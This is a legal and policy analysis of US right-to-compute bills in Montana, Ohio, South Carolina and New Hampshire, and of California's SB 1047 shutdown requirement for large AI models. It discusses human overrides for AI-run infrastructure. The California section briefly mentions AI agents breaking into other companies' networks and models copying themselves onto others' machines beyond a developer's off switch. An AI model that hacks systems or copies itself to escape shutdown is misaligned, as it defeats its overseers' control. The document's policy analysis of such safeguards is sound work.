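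The Act also names "the ISO/IEC 4200 artificial intelligence standard". This is almost certainly a mistake for ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for managing AI within an organisation. The error was already in the February amendment and is still in the Montana Code. It should cause little trouble, because the Act accepts any other nationally or internationally recognised framework for managing AI risk, and 42001 qualifies.

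The deployer must write the policy "after deploying the system", but the Act sets no deadline. A plant can therefore lawfully start using AI without a policy, although a long delay would be hard to call reasonable. This order is odd because an engineer who identifies a danger before installation can change the design, whereas afterwards the plant may already have removed its old controls.

No agency collects or checks the policies, and deployers face no penalty for failing to write one. The introduced bill had no penalty either, so even its shutdown requirement would have depended partly on deployers' willingness to comply. The policy might matter most in a lawsuit after an accident, when an injured person could argue that the lack of a reasonable policy was evidence of negligence.

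### A water plant under both versions

In a hypothetical town of 8,000 people, an AI system controls the pumps that fill the storage tanks and keep the water mains pressurized. At 2 a.m. a faulty sensor reports that a nearly empty tank is full, and the AI stops the pumps. The tank will run dry in three hours, and low pressure can then let contaminated groundwater leak into the pipes.

Under the introduced bill, the town would already have needed a way to disconnect the AI from the pumps, as well as staff who could run them. The bill did not define a reasonable time, but a court would presumably consider how soon people could be harmed. An on-call operator who could reach the plant in 40 minutes would probably be quick enough, unlike a contractor who could not come until morning. The town would also have had to test its fallback plan, perhaps by running the plant for a shift without the AI.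 That could have revealed a broken hand control before anyone depended on it.

The operator would also have had to consider the effects of the changeover. Restarting every pump at once could cause a pressure surge and burst a main, so restarting them one at a time might be safer.

The enacted version applies only if the AI system counts as critical. It probably does, since deciding whether a town has water is consequential in the ordinary sense. The town must then write a risk policy at some point after switching the system on. A careful town would include a manual override and practise using it, but another might write only that staff will watch for alarms and telephone the supplier.

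An expert witness could argue that a reasonable policy for water pumps must include a way to run them by hand. If a court agreed, part of the deleted requirement would still apply, because the policy must be "reasonable". But the enacted clause requires the town only to "develop" its policy, whereas the introduced bill required deployers to "implement, annually review, and test" theirs. The town could write a good plan for manual operation, never train anyone to carry it out, and still argue that it had complied.

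The town might not need to write a new document. America's Water Infrastructure Act, a 2018 federal law, requires water systems that serve more than 3,300 people to assess their risks and prepare an emergency response plan. Montana's clause accepts "a plan prepared under federal requirements" and does not require the plan to address AI, so the town could point to an emergency plan it finished before buying the AI system. A court might well insist that the plan cover the AI's dangers, because otherwise many utilities would have nothing to do under the Montana law.

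The override would have cost many water plants little, because pump panels commonly have a manual switch already in case ordinary automatic controls fail. An opponent of the requirement could reasonably call it unnecessary for such plants. It would have mattered later, when a town that had relied on AI for years wanted to save money by removing the hand controls or the night staff. The bill as introduced would have limited such cuts, but the Act leaves them mostly to the town's judgement.

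In California, Senator Jerry McNerney proposed a different kind of human control in Senate Bill 833 of 2025. When state agencies used AI in critical infrastructure, a person would monitor the system in real time and approve its actions before it carried them out. At the water plant, an operator could then have refused to let the system stop the pumps. This would cost more than an override, however, because someone would have to watch all night, and it would sacrifice much of automation's speed and labour savings.

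### Reports of a shutdown requirement

Many people mistakenly believe that Montana's Act requires a shutdown mechanism, partly because of the bill's title in legislative databases. The amendment corrected the long title but not the one-line title, which LegiScan, FastDemocracy and the news tracker by Olness and Dietrich all use. Read literally, the one-line title's phrase "requiring shutdowns of AI controlled critical infrastructure" means that infrastructure such as power plants must close, which no version of the bill required.

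Other trackers are more accurate but can still mislead. Digital Policy Alert's *Right to Compute Act (SB 212)* (2025) correctly describes the override in the introduced bill, but its status entry lists the bill as "under deliberation", so a reader could take the January version for the latest one. BillTrack50's AI-written summary correctly describes a duty to develop a risk management policy.

Supporters of the law also spread the mistake. On 21 April 2025, the campaign group RightToCompute.ai issued a press release that lists a shutdown mechanism and an annual risk review as safeguards in the new law. The release, reproduced in Journal of Cyber Policy's *Montana Governor Signs Right to Compute Act into Law* (2025), puts both descriptions in quotation marks, but the quoted phrases appear in neither the introduced bill nor the Act. It also quotes the "public health or safety" limit that the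 legislature had dropped, so the writer probably worked from the January text. *Montana Leads the Nation with Groundbreaking Right to Compute Act*, a local news story from westernmt.news, repeats both safeguards.

The Montana Senate Republicans' own announcement makes a milder version of the error. In *Groundbreaking ‘Right to Compute’ legislation signed into law*, Schmauch writes that facilities must form "annual contingency plans" for losing control of AI systems that make decisions. This resembles the policy in the introduced bill. The Act has no annual requirement and does not mention a loss of control.

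Journalists made similar mistakes while the bill was still in the legislature. On 24 March, almost a month after the committee had deleted the override, Desroches reported that the bill set up ways to return a critical AI system to human control in an emergency. The Daily Montanan was more accurate in describing a risk management policy "to fall back on if there are issues", though the policy does not have to include a fallback.

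These errors could mislead legislators in other states. A Michigan legislator who took the Mackinac Center's advice and copied the Act would get only a duty to write a policy. To get the override, the legislator would have to copy section 4 of the bill as Zolnikov introduced it.

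## The model bill and its versions in Ohio and South Carolina

Unlike Montana's Act, the model bill of the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC) contains no infrastructure duty, not even a requirement for a written policy. ALEC is a non-profit founded in 1973. Its members are companies, free-market groups and state legislators, most of whom are Republicans. Members draft model bills, which legislators can introduce in their own states with or without changes. Critics object that this lets companies help write state law. A model bill has no legal force, but it lets a law from one state spread quickly to others.

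### What ALEC kept and what it dropped

ALEC's model repeats most of Montana's Act almost word for word, including the definition of computational resources, the strict scrutiny test and the four compelling interests. It also keeps the clause about restrictions that infringe "citizens' fundamental rights to property and free expression", so a state that enacted the model would also have Montana's uncertainty about whether strict scrutiny applies to every restriction on computing. The model directs the state to put the act in the part of its code on takings of private property, as Montana did.

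The model bill leaves a blank where legislators must name the parts of their state constitution that support the right. Montana's finding relies on both property and free expression, while the model bill's finding mentions only the right to acquire, possess and protect property. A court would judge that finding under its own state's constitution, so it could carry more weight in one state than in another.

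ALEC left out Montana's section on AI-controlled infrastructure and its related definitions. Yet the first compelling interest listed in the model is still to ensure that a critical infrastructure facility controlled by AI "develops a risk management policy". This item matches a duty elsewhere in Montana's Act, but the model contains no such duty.

The item would still have some effect if a later legislature or a county required power stations to write such policies, because a court would already have the enacting legislature's statement that the purpose was compelling. Until then, a power company could put an AI system in charge of a substation without any plan. The model bill also does not define a critical infrastructure facility, so a hospital or a grain terminal could dispute whether a later rule fell within the listed interest.

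ALEC's model bill neither requires a human override nor lists one as a compelling interest, and it gives no reason for the omission. This goes against the advice of Barkley and Chinault, prominent supporters of right-to-compute laws, who include safeguards for critical infrastructure among their principles for a good law. They accept that legislators can require "human override mechanisms" at sensitive sites without undermining the right.

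### Ohio's version of the right

Representatives Tex Fischer and Steve Demetriou, both Republicans, introduced Ohio's House Bill 392 in July 2025. They kept Montana's idea but rewrote most of its language. The bill's main provision would protect any "person" who lawfully uses, develops, deploys or possesses a computational resource. Local governments and state agencies could limit these activities only through rules narrowly tailored to a compelling interest.

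This wording avoids several of the doubts about Montana's Act. "Person" ordinarily includes corporations in Ohio statutes, so companies would clearly have the right. The bill has no clause about property and expression that could narrow the test. The word "development" extends the protection to training a model as well as running one. The bill's title refers to limiting "further regulation", but a city also could not "maintain" an offending rule, so the bill would reach ordinances already in force.

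Ohio's bill binds fewer public bodies than Montana's Act and ALEC's model, which apply to the state as a whole. The Ohio bill defines "state agency" to exclude the General Assembly, so the legislature could still restrict computing by statute, for instance by requiring AI systems to have an off switch.

The definition of a compelling interest differs too. In ALEC's model, an interest qualifies only if the government cannot achieve it "through less restrictive means", while in Ohio's bill, it qualifies if the government cannot achieve it "without burdening the lawful use of computational resources". A city could control a data centre's noise with a decibel limit or a ban. Both burden computing, so controlling noise meets Ohio's definition. The ban could then fail only for not being narrowly tailored.

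But the Ohio wording could also hurt a local government. Suppose a town limited data centres to save water when repairing leaking mains would have saved just as much. Because the repairs would not burden anyone's use of a computer, a data-centre company could argue that the town's interest was not compelling.

### The committee's changes to the list of interests

Ohio's House Technology and Innovation Committee approved an amended bill in June 2026. The amendment added the words "in protecting the public" to the definition of a compelling interest, which brings the bill closer to Montana's wording. With this change, a city would find it harder to defend a restriction whose real purpose was to raise revenue.

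The committee also rewrote the item on nuisances. The introduced bill listed "preventing and remediating" public nuisances from physical data-centre infrastructure. The amended text lists only "remediating" them, but covers all "computational resource infrastructure". A town dealing with a noisy home server could now point to a listed interest, which the earlier wording probably did not allow. A county that wanted noise rules before a data centre opened would have a weaker case, because prevention is no longer listed. The county could still argue that the list is incomplete, since lawyers usually read "including" as introducing examples, but Ohio's bill lacks Montana's explicit "but is not limited to".

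A new item covers rules on how public employees use AI. Without it, a state agency that told staff not to paste confidential records into a chatbot might have had to defend the instruction under strict scrutiny. The item does not cover pupils, so a school district that banned AI on pupils' own laptops would need another justification. The listed interest in protecting minors from harmful AI content fits deepfakes much better than cheating on essays.

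The committee did not change the infrastructure item, which makes "the continued and reliable operation of critical infrastructure facilities" a compelling interest. The item is much broader than the corresponding one in Montana's Act and ALEC's model. A county that required a manual override at every AI-run pumping station could rely on it directly.

### Ohio's infrastructure duty

Ohio's bill would also require more of infrastructure operators than Montana's Act does. Anyone who operates an AI system that wholly or partly controls a critical infrastructure facility must "implement" a risk management policy, whereas a Montana deployer need only develop one. The operator must do so "before or within a reasonable period after" deployment, so a plant could start using AI before it had a policy.

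The bill covers every AI system that controls a facility, with no equivalent of Montana's undefined term "consequential decision". It makes two exceptions. An operator needs no policy if the system is "capable of" only procedural or preparatory tasks, or of carrying out decisions a person has already made. The operator also needs no policy for a tool used exclusively for cybersecurity or against viruses and other malware.

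The first exception depends on what the system can do, while Montana's depends on what someone intended it to do. A utility that connected a general language model to its pumps could not claim that the model could do only narrow tasks, and Ohio's bill has no separate exemption for chatbots.

Like Montana, Ohio borrows its list of facilities from a trespass law. *H.B. 392 Bill Analysis* (Fleeson, 2025) gives railroad property and the electronic assets of a municipal electric utility as examples. *Fiscal Note & Local Impact Statement* (Cape, 2025) points out that public bodies, too, would have to pay for a policy if they let AI control such facilities. The bill would thus limit a city's power to regulate and also impose a duty on it as the owner of a power or water system.

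As introduced, the bill required each policy to conform to the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), another recognised standard, and all applicable federal regulations. The committee kept the requirement to follow federal regulations but let operators choose between the NIST framework and another recognised standard. The amended text still repeats Montana's apparent misprint, the "4200 standard", but an operator can choose any other recognised standard instead.

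The change from "all" to "either" probably spared operators some duplicated paperwork, but it may also have removed the closest the bill came to requiring an override. The introduced bill required a water plant's policy to conform to the NIST framework, which recommends a means of override, so an inspector or an injured customer could have argued that a plant with no manual control was breaking the law. The amended bill lets the plant choose a different standard.

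The argument might have failed even before the change. The framework is only guidance, so it is unclear what a policy must contain to "conform" to it. The bill also sets no penalty and requires no agency to read the policies. Neither version mentions shutdown.

### Arguments for and against Ohio's bill

The Ohio House's witness list for the committee's hearings has eight proponents (including the two sponsors), three interested parties and one opponent. The proponents came mostly from free-market groups and the Ohio Chamber of Commerce. None of the witnesses represented an AI safety organisation.

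Thierer (2026) argues for the bill as economic policy in *R Street Testimony in Support of OH House Bill 392*, which the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, submitted in February. Thierer contrasts the United States, which mostly left internet companies free to experiment, with Europe, which regulated them heavily. Thierer counts 18 American and two European companies among the 25 largest digital companies by market value, and concludes that Ohio should offer an alternative to states considering AI rules on the European model.

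The comparison does not show how much regulation contributed to the gap, since American companies also had easier access to investment and a large market with one main language. It also fits this bill poorly, because the state rules that worry Thierer are mostly statutes, and House Bill 392 would leave Ohio's legislature free to pass similar ones.

Reason Foundation's *Ohio House Bill 392 would clarify the right to compute* (2025) makes a related mistake. It praises the right for requiring a state legislature to weigh the burdens of proposed legislation, but Ohio's version does not require this. Reason, a libertarian think tank, testified as an interested party because it saw two flaws in the bill's list of compelling interests.

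Reason feared that the item on deepfakes would permit laws that punish an AI company for what a malicious user does with its model, because the item does not specify whose conduct the government may restrict. Montana's Act and ALEC's model avoid the problem by referring to a person who knowingly distributes the harmful content. Ohio's committee could have copied their wording but left the item unchanged. Still, an item on the list only establishes that a purpose is compelling. A city that fined a developer for every misuse of its model would also have to show that the rule was narrowly tailored, which would be hard if the rule ignored the person responsible.

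Reason also objected to the nuisance item, warning that hostile local governments could wait until a company had built a data centre and then use nuisance rules as a pretext to raise its energy rates and extract revenue. This seems less likely, because higher electricity charges do not reduce noise or any other ordinary nuisance. If anything, the committee's amendment made the timing worse from Reason's point of view by removing prevention, which lets a company know the rules before it builds, and keeping remediation, which happens afterwards.

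A more accurate argument for the bill concerns local government. In *A smart AI rule to run in the AI race*, written for the Buckeye Institute, an Ohio think tank, Prabhakar (2025) says the bill would prevent a patchwork of contradictory local rules. The bill would discourage such rules, but it would not create the "single, clear regulatory environment" that Prabhakar promises, because each city could still adopt its own restrictions and defend them in court. Prabhakar also describes the infrastructure duty as a safety standard for AI developers, but it falls on whoever operates an AI system at a facility.

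The opposition to House Bill 392 came from environmental groups. The only opponent on the witness list was Helena Volzer of the Alliance for the Great Lakes, in November 2025. In June 2026, at a Senate committee hearing on House Bill 646, a separate data-centre bill, the Ohio Environmental Council Action Fund asked senators not to add House Bill 392 to that package (Rutschilling 2026, *Interested Party Testimony*). Rutschilling objected that local governments would have to prove a compelling interest in court, and that the list of interests does not include protecting a local water supply. According to the testimony, a very large data centre uses one to five million gallons of water a day.

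Rutschilling is right about the list, but a town would still have an argument. Ohio's trespass law counts water treatment plants as critical infrastructure, so the town could argue that a data centre's demand threatened the plant's "continued and reliable operation". The town would have to pay lawyers to test this argument, which would help in a serious shortage but do much less to protect a lake or a neighbour's well.

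### Local bans and home rule

The dispute over local control became more pressing in November 2026, when Ohio voters approved all 21 local ballot questions that restricted or banned data centres, according to *Data center action one question facing Ohio lawmakers during lame duck* (Donaldson, 2026). By passing House Bill 392, legislators would put their own constituents' decisions at risk. Local governments could not enforce or maintain such measures unless they survived strict scrutiny, and a complete ban probably would not.

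Ohio's bill might not bind cities even if it passed. The state's constitution gives cities and villages home rule, the power to govern themselves and adopt local regulations that do not conflict with the state's "general laws". In *City of Canton v. State* (2002), the Ohio Supreme Court considered a statute that stopped local governments from keeping manufactured homes out of residential areas. The court held that the statute was not a general law, partly because it only limited what cities could legislate and set no rule of conduct for citizens generally. The statute therefore could not override Canton's zoning.

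House Bill 392's central sentence is much the same kind of limit. The state could reply that courts should read the bill as a whole, and that the infrastructure duty sets a rule of conduct. But that duty applies to a small group of operators and has little to do with zoning, so a city would have a good argument. Townships and most counties would have a weaker one, because they lack the same constitutional home-rule powers.

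### South Carolina's bill

Representatives Guffey, Pope and Oremus filed South Carolina's House Bill 4657 in December 2025. Unlike Ohio's bill, it is nearly a copy of Montana's Act. It has the same test and compelling interests, and covers all state and local government. It also includes the infrastructure duty that ALEC dropped from its model bill, so the South Carolina drafters must have worked from Montana's text and not only from the model.

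South Carolina's bill copies Montana's text, including its problems. It requires a policy only "after deploying the system", exempts many chatbots, names the "ISO/IEC 4200" standard and does not define "consequential decision". A plan prepared under federal requirements counts as compliance, and the bill does not require an override or mention shutdown.

South Carolina's bill and Montana's Act differ mainly in the facilities they cover. South Carolina's bill uses a federal definition of critical infrastructure, which covers systems and assets so vital to the United States that losing them would seriously damage national security, the economy or public health. Montana's Act uses a list that includes any water treatment works. An AI system running the water plant of a town of 8,000 people could fall under Montana's duty but not South Carolina's, because losing one small plant would hardly weaken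 the country. But the federal definition could cover a major hospital network, which Montana's list omits.

### Whether a second state has followed Montana

Only Montana and Arizona appear to have enacted a right to compute by early December 2026, and Arizona's law is much narrower. Barkley and Chinault's survey from the spring shows only Montana's measure as law and lists none from Idaho or South Dakota.

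South Carolina's bill expired without passing. Legislators must refile unpassed bills when the General Assembly returns in January 2027 (South Carolina Association of Counties, 2026).

Ohio's bill is still pending, but the full House has not voted on it. This legislature's last chance to pass anything is in the weeks after the November election, according to *Lame duck is an opportunity for legislators to act on data centers* (Bryden, 2026). Bryden, of the research group Policy Matters Ohio, wants legislators to use those weeks to tighten control of data centres, and House Bill 646 is competing for the same few sitting days. AI regulation is also unlikely to pass before the deadline, according to *Ohio likely won’t pass AI regulations before year ends* (Trau, 2026). Ohio may therefore end the year without new limits on AI or a right that would restrict such limits.

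| Text | Who is bound by the right | Test for a restriction | Infrastructure duty | Shutdown mentioned? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALEC model act | All state and local government | Demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling interest | None, though ensuring a risk policy is a listed interest | No |
| Ohio HB 392, as introduced | State agencies and local governments, but not the General Assembly | Narrowly tailored to a compelling interest | Implement a policy that conforms to the NIST framework, another recognised standard and federal regulations | No |
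| Ohio HB 392, as amended in committee | Same as introduced | Same, but the interest must concern protecting the public | Implement a policy that conforms to federal regulations and either the NIST framework or another recognised standard | No |
| South Carolina H. 4657 | All state and local government | Demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling interest | Develop a reasonable policy after deployment that considers a recognised framework | No |

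## New Hampshire's failed amendment and bill

In 2025 and 2026, New Hampshire's legislature considered two right-to-compute measures sponsored by Keith Ammon, a Republican representative from New Boston. The first, an amendment to the state constitution that would have protected individuals, failed in the House. The second, a statute similar to Montana's that would have protected companies as well, stalled in the Senate.

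### The constitutional amendment

Ammon and two colleagues introduced Constitutional Amendment Concurrent Resolution 6 (CACR 6) in January 2025, three months before Montana's law took effect. The amendment, New Hampshire General Court's *Relating to the right to compute* (2025), declares that the right of individuals to "freely access, use, and employ computation resources" "shall not be infringed". It also forbids "discriminatory rates, restrictions, or limitations that unreasonably burden this right".

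These sentences are hard to reconcile, because the first allows no exceptions, not even for crimes, while the second implies that government may impose a reasonable burden. The Second Amendment to the US Constitution also says "shall not be infringed", and courts have never read those words to forbid every gun law. A New Hampshire court would probably have allowed some restrictions on computing too, but it would have had to choose the test for judging them itself, because CACR 6 mentions neither a compelling interest nor narrow tailoring.

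"Rates" presumably means prices for services such as electricity. A resident who ran a large home server might have used the amendment to challenge a special tariff on heavy computer use. A data-centre company would have had more difficulty, because the right belongs to "individuals". In *Mohamad v. Palestinian Authority* (2012), the US Supreme Court held that this word ordinarily means human beings, not organisations. The company could still have argued that a restriction on its data centre burdened the individuals who used its services.

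A constitutional right to compute would have bound the legislature, which a statute cannot do. If legislators had later required a state licence to run any AI model above a certain size, even at home, a resident could have used CACR 6 to ask a court to strike down the licensing law. If the right were only statutory, legislators could write an exception into the licensing law. Even without an exception, courts usually let a later, specific law prevail over an earlier, general one.

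The amendment would also have been hard to adopt and equally hard to correct, because changing New Hampshire's constitution requires approval from three-fifths of all members of each chamber and then from two-thirds of those voting on the question. Voters would have decided on CACR 6 in November 2026.

The House Judiciary Committee held the resolution for most of 2025, then voted 17–0 on 12 November to recommend killing it. The House agreed by voice vote on 7 January 2026. The New Hampshire General Court's docket records no reasons. Legislators may have been unwilling to make such loose wording permanent. Public opposition is a less likely explanation, since Cornerstone's *CACR6* (2026), a tracking page from a conservative New Hampshire advocacy group, shows eight submissions in favour and eight against.

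McCalmont, a data scientist from Hollis, supported the amendment. *CACR6 (Right to Compute)* compares government control of AI to a world in which only the government has guns, and warns that regulation could reserve computing for a few politically connected corporations. This argument for protecting individuals against both the state and large companies suits CACR 6 better than the bill that followed.

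### The wording of HB 1124

On the day the House killed CACR 6, it received Ammon's replacement, House Bill 1124. New Hampshire General Court's *An Act relative to the right to compute* (2026) closely follows the ALEC model but rewrites its main sentence. Under the bill, no government entity could restrict the private ownership or lawful use of computational resources, "or otherwise infringe upon a person's rights to property, free expression, or privacy" regarding them. The only exceptions are restrictions "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest".

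HB 1124's wording removes an ambiguity in Montana's Act, under which a city can argue that strict scrutiny applies only to restrictions that infringe property or free expression. Because the bill uses "or", a restriction on using a computer would face strict scrutiny whether or not it also infringed another right. The bill also replaces "citizens'" with "a person's", and New Hampshire's general rules for reading statutes allow "person" to include a corporation.

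Another change, perhaps accidental, would have weakened towns' legal case for zoning. Like Montana's Act, HB 1124 defines "government action" as a rule that restricts the "common or intended use" of computational resources, but the bill never uses the term outside its definition. A Montana city can try to argue from that definition that zoning restricts only a computer's location, not its common use. A New Hampshire town could have made a similar argument about the words "make use of", but without a definition to support it.

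The bill's finding cites more of the state constitution than Montana's does. It adds the privacy article, which voters approved in 2018 to protect people from government intrusion into their private information. That article could help someone who runs a model at home because they want to keep medical records off a company's servers. The finding also cites article 30 as a guarantee of free expression. This looks like a mistake, because article 30 protects what legislators say in debate.

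HB 1124 does not require shutdown or impose any duty on infrastructure operators. Like the ALEC model, it names a risk management policy for AI-controlled infrastructure as a compelling interest but does not require anyone to write one. Some supporters described this item more broadly than its text supports. Hedger (2026), in *New Hampshire HB 1124, The Right to Compute Act*, written for the internet trade association NetChoice, says the bill lists "ensuring safety" in such infrastructure as a compelling interest. The listed item covers only a written policy, though a state agency that required a human override at a water plant could have argued that the override served an unlisted interest of the same importance.

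### Passage in the House and interim study in the Senate

The House Commerce and Consumer Affairs Committee approved the bill 15–0 on 3 March 2026. Eight days later, the House passed it without amendment on the consent calendar, a list of bills the House approves together without debate. ALEC Action, ALEC's lobbying affiliate, told senators in its letter *Support for New Hampshire HB 1124, Relative to the Right to Compute* (2026) that the House had approved the bill unanimously. But the House took a voice vote, so individual votes were not recorded.

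In an email about the bill that week, reported in Business NH Magazine's *'Right to compute' bill passes House while proposed data center precautions flop*, Ammon compared logic gates, the tiny circuits from which computers are built, to letters of the alphabet. The First Amendment stops government from restricting how people combine letters unless it meets a very high standard, and Ammon wanted the same protection for combinations of logic gates.

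The comparison works fairly well for software, which people write and share much as they do text, but less well for buildings. A newspaper's articles have strong constitutional protection, while its printing plant must obey the same zoning and noise rules as other factories. HB 1124 doesn't distinguish between software and buildings, so a town would face strict scrutiny whether it banned a program or limited where a data centre could be built.

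The public response was much less favourable than the House vote. Cornerstone's *HB1124* (2026) counts 11 submissions in support, 96 opposed and one neutral. These figures don't measure public opinion as a poll would, because people who dislike a bill have more reason to write in. Still, the bill drew far more submissions than CACR 6, which had 16 in total.

FastDemocracy lists 13 opponents who sent written testimony to the House committee, 12 of whom gave New Hampshire addresses. Three of the four supporters wrote from outside the state on behalf of national groups. The one neutral witness, ALEC's Jake Morabito, nevertheless called the right to compute "an excellent first step".

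Alyssa Goss, an opponent from Henniker, called the bill "blatantly a hand out to data centers". Goss argued that residents have a right to decide what gets built in their communities, and that the bill would take that right away to benefit foreign corporations.

The Senate Judiciary Committee heard the bill on 21 April and later voted 5–0 to refer it to interim study. The full Senate agreed by voice vote on 14 May. Interim study lets a committee keep examining an idea after the session, but supporters would have to file a new bill in 2027. The New Hampshire General Court's docket lists no reason for the referral.

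Data centres may have been a factor. On the same day, the House tabled Senate Bill 439, which had begun as a Democratic proposal to regulate data centres. Ammon and Diane Pauer, another Republican, had rewritten it to limit local regulation of them instead. According to New Hampshire Bulletin's *Bill would forbid NH towns from enacting regulations specific to data centers* (2026), their amendment would have allowed data centres "by right" in commercial and industrial zones and stopped towns from treating them more strictly than other businesses there.

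A House committee had backed the amendment 11–9 on party lines, but the full House voted 304–11 to table the bill, on a motion from Ammon. Governor Kelly Ayotte had opposed large data centres on television that week because of their effect on energy costs. Rayno (2026), in the state politics column *Distant Dome*, suggests this may be why the bill "died without a fight". Senators could have had the same worry about HB 1124, but the only evidence is the timing. They may instead have wanted longer to consider a broad and untested right.

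### Individuals or data centres

According to Gizmodo, critics warn that right-to-compute laws could help large corporations most, because they limit state and local regulation. Supporters of HB 1124 denied this. In *Testimony in Support of HB 1124*, written for the Abundance Institute, Chinault says the bill is "not about favoring large companies over individuals" and that restrictions on computing often hurt students, researchers and small firms first. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance (2026) also expected the benefits to reach people starting "kitchen-table businesses" with new digital tools.

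As written, HB 1124 protects computers of any size, because its definition of computational resources has no size limit. The Pauer–Ammon amendment shows that a drafter can distinguish data centres from other computing facilities. Its definition of a data centre excluded facilities that took up less than a quarter of a site's floor area and those that a business used only for its own work there.

In practice, the bill would probably have helped data centres more. It would have restrained towns and state agencies but not the legislature, which could have overridden it with another statute. New Hampshire's towns also lack the constitutional home-rule powers that might protect Ohio's cities from a similar bill. Towns mostly regulate land and buildings and have little to do with the software people run at home, so most of the restrictions they would have had to defend would have concerned physical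 sites, and the companies that build there can afford to sue.

Some supporters had these restrictions in mind. Reason Foundation's *New Hampshire House Bill 1124 would guarantee the “Right to Compute”* (2026) lists data-centre moratoriums and "discriminatory energy use regulation" among the measures that the bill would make policymakers weigh carefully. Chinault says the bill would prevent bans based solely on scale, energy use or computational intensity. Such bans would rarely affect a student. If a town prohibited computing sites that drew more than five megawatts, a home server using one kilowatt would draw 1/5,000 of the limit.

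The argument about small firms is stronger where a rule has no size threshold. A permit that costs $20,000 in legal and engineering fees would be trivial for a company building a $1 billion data centre but could stop a start-up with one room of servers. Rayno counts more than a dozen small and medium-sized data centres in New Hampshire, so not every company with a claim under HB 1124 would have been large. Start-ups that rent computing power could also benefit if more data centres made it cheaper.

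In *New Hampshire HB1124, relative to the right to compute*, Morabito (2026) makes a different argument for small businesses, that state AI laws burden them with reports and the risk of lawsuits. HB 1124 would have done little about this, because those laws come from legislatures. Morabito also says government would have to justify new burdens "before they can take effect". The bill creates no such review, so a rule would have applied until someone persuaded a court to block it. The bill also has no enforcement section, and Chinault suggested adding one to explain how citizens and businesses could dispute a violation. Without one, the owner of a single home server would have been much less likely than a developer to use the right.

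Supporters have a stronger case on nuisances. ALEC Action correctly told senators that the bill explicitly allows government to address nuisances from data centres. Like Montana's Act, the bill lists "taking actions to prevent or abate" them as a compelling interest. A town could therefore act before a data centre opened.

Reason Foundation raised much the same objection to this item as it had to Ohio's, and asked legislators to bar towns from declaring a data centre a nuisance after approving it. That would protect investors from a shift in politics, but some nuisances, such as noise from cooling fans, become obvious only once a data centre is running. The House passed the bill without the requested change.

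However, the nuisance item covers only some of what residents object to. In May 2026, for example, the entrepreneur Thomas Moulton proposed turning a vacant warehouse in Nottingham, a small town in the south-east of the state, into a data centre. According to NHPR's *As Nottingham continues to address backlash to data center proposal* (2026), an online petition gathered more than 25,000 signatures, and Moulton withdrew the application hours before a planning board meeting. Kristen Lamb, a member of the town's conservation committee, had raised concerns about noise, water quality and electricity bills.

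Under HB 1124, the town could have used the nuisance item to deal with constant noise or a polluted well, but not higher electricity bills, which are not ordinarily a nuisance. A moratorium, which Lamb said residents were interested in, would have been harder to defend than a noise limit because it would also have stopped data centres that were quiet and used little water. The critics are therefore right that the bill would have reduced local control over data centres, even though it would have let towns deal with some of the harm.

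Chinault also testified that the bill would not exempt computing from "generally applicable regulations", but the bill's text, like Montana's Act, has no exception for them. The Pauer–Ammon amendment would have expressly let towns apply their general ordinances to data centres. On this point, the bill that the House passed without debate in March could have protected data centres more than the amendment it set aside in May.

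## California: shutdown of large models from SB 1047 to the 2026 proposals

California has no right-to-compute law, and its legislators have been more concerned with making sure someone can shut down the largest AI models. Senate Bill 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to build in a way to shut them down. SB 53, the milder law Newsom signed a year later, does not. Newsom returned to the idea in September 2026, after AI agents had broken into other companies' systems. On 7 December, legislators introduced two bills that would let the state suspend or slow the largest developers' work.

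### The full shutdown duty in SB 1047

State senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The legislature passed it on 29 August after what Inside Global Tech called "months of high-profile debate and amendments". LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists amended versions from May, June, July and August. Some well-known criticisms of the shutdown duty apply much more to the early versions than to the final one.

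The final text of SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, required a developer to have "the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown" before training a covered model. Montana's Act, by contrast, lets a power station's operator write its risk policy after the AI is running.

To be covered, a model had to be trained with more than 10^26 calculations, and that computing had to cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. A home computer is far too slow to train such a model. A graphics card that performs 100 trillion calculations a second would need about 32,000 years to reach 10^26.

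Amendments added the cost condition. An earlier version, summarised in a California Senate committee analysis, covered any model trained with more than 10^26 calculations and any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as one. That wording might have covered a small company that found a cheap way to match the leading models of 2024. The final version excluded such a company. It also meant that if the price of computing halved, a developer could do twice as many calculations before reaching the $100 million threshold.

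"Full shutdown" meant stopping the training of a covered model and stopping any covered model or derivative that the developer controlled. A derivative could be an exact copy, a copy combined with other software, or a copy altered by a modest amount of fine-tuning (extra training).

Suppose a developer runs a model on 20,000 chips in its own data centre and 5,000 rented ones while training a successor. It has also published the model's weights, which 10,000 people have downloaded. A full shutdown would require it to halt the training run and stop the model on all 25,000 chips, but not to do anything about the downloaded copies. It is less clear whether the developer would have to shut down a copy that a cloud company hosts under licence, because the bill did not define control. That would probably depend on whether the contract let the developer withdraw the model.

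The bill limited the shutdown requirement to copies under the developer's control because a developer has no practical way to stop a model on someone else's computer. The developer could ship the weights with a program that checks for a shutdown signal, but the computer's owner could delete that program and run the weights with another. Requiring developers to be able to stop every copy would therefore have effectively banned publishing the weights of covered models.

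The same line left out stolen copies and any copy that a model had made of itself on somebody else's machines. These are among the cases in which people would most want an off switch. SB 1047 tried mainly to prevent them by requiring developers to protect their weights against theft before training began. The shutdown duty would still have worked against an AI agent that broke into another company's network while its weights stayed on the developer's servers, since the agent stops when inference stops.

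SB 1047 left the decision to shut down with the developer. The developer's safety protocol had to describe in detail the conditions under which the developer would carry out a full shutdown, and the developer had to take into account the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. Montana's bill, as introduced, has a very similar sentence about disruption that also uses the term "full shutdown", so its drafters may well have borrowed from California.

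Under SB 1047, the attorney general could have sued a developer that lacked the capability to shut down its model and asked a court for an injunction, but no official could have ordered a shutdown. The court could have fined the developer only if a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum fine for a first violation was 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, which would be $10 million if that computing cost $100 million.

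The bill's separate shutdown duty for large computing clusters was part of a requirement that a California Assembly committee analysis calls "know your customer", the term banks use for checks on their clients. The duty applied when a customer rented enough computing power to train a covered model, and only to clusters capable of at least 10^20 calculations a second, as much as a million of the graphics cards in the example above. Renting a few chips to run a downloaded model would not have triggered it.

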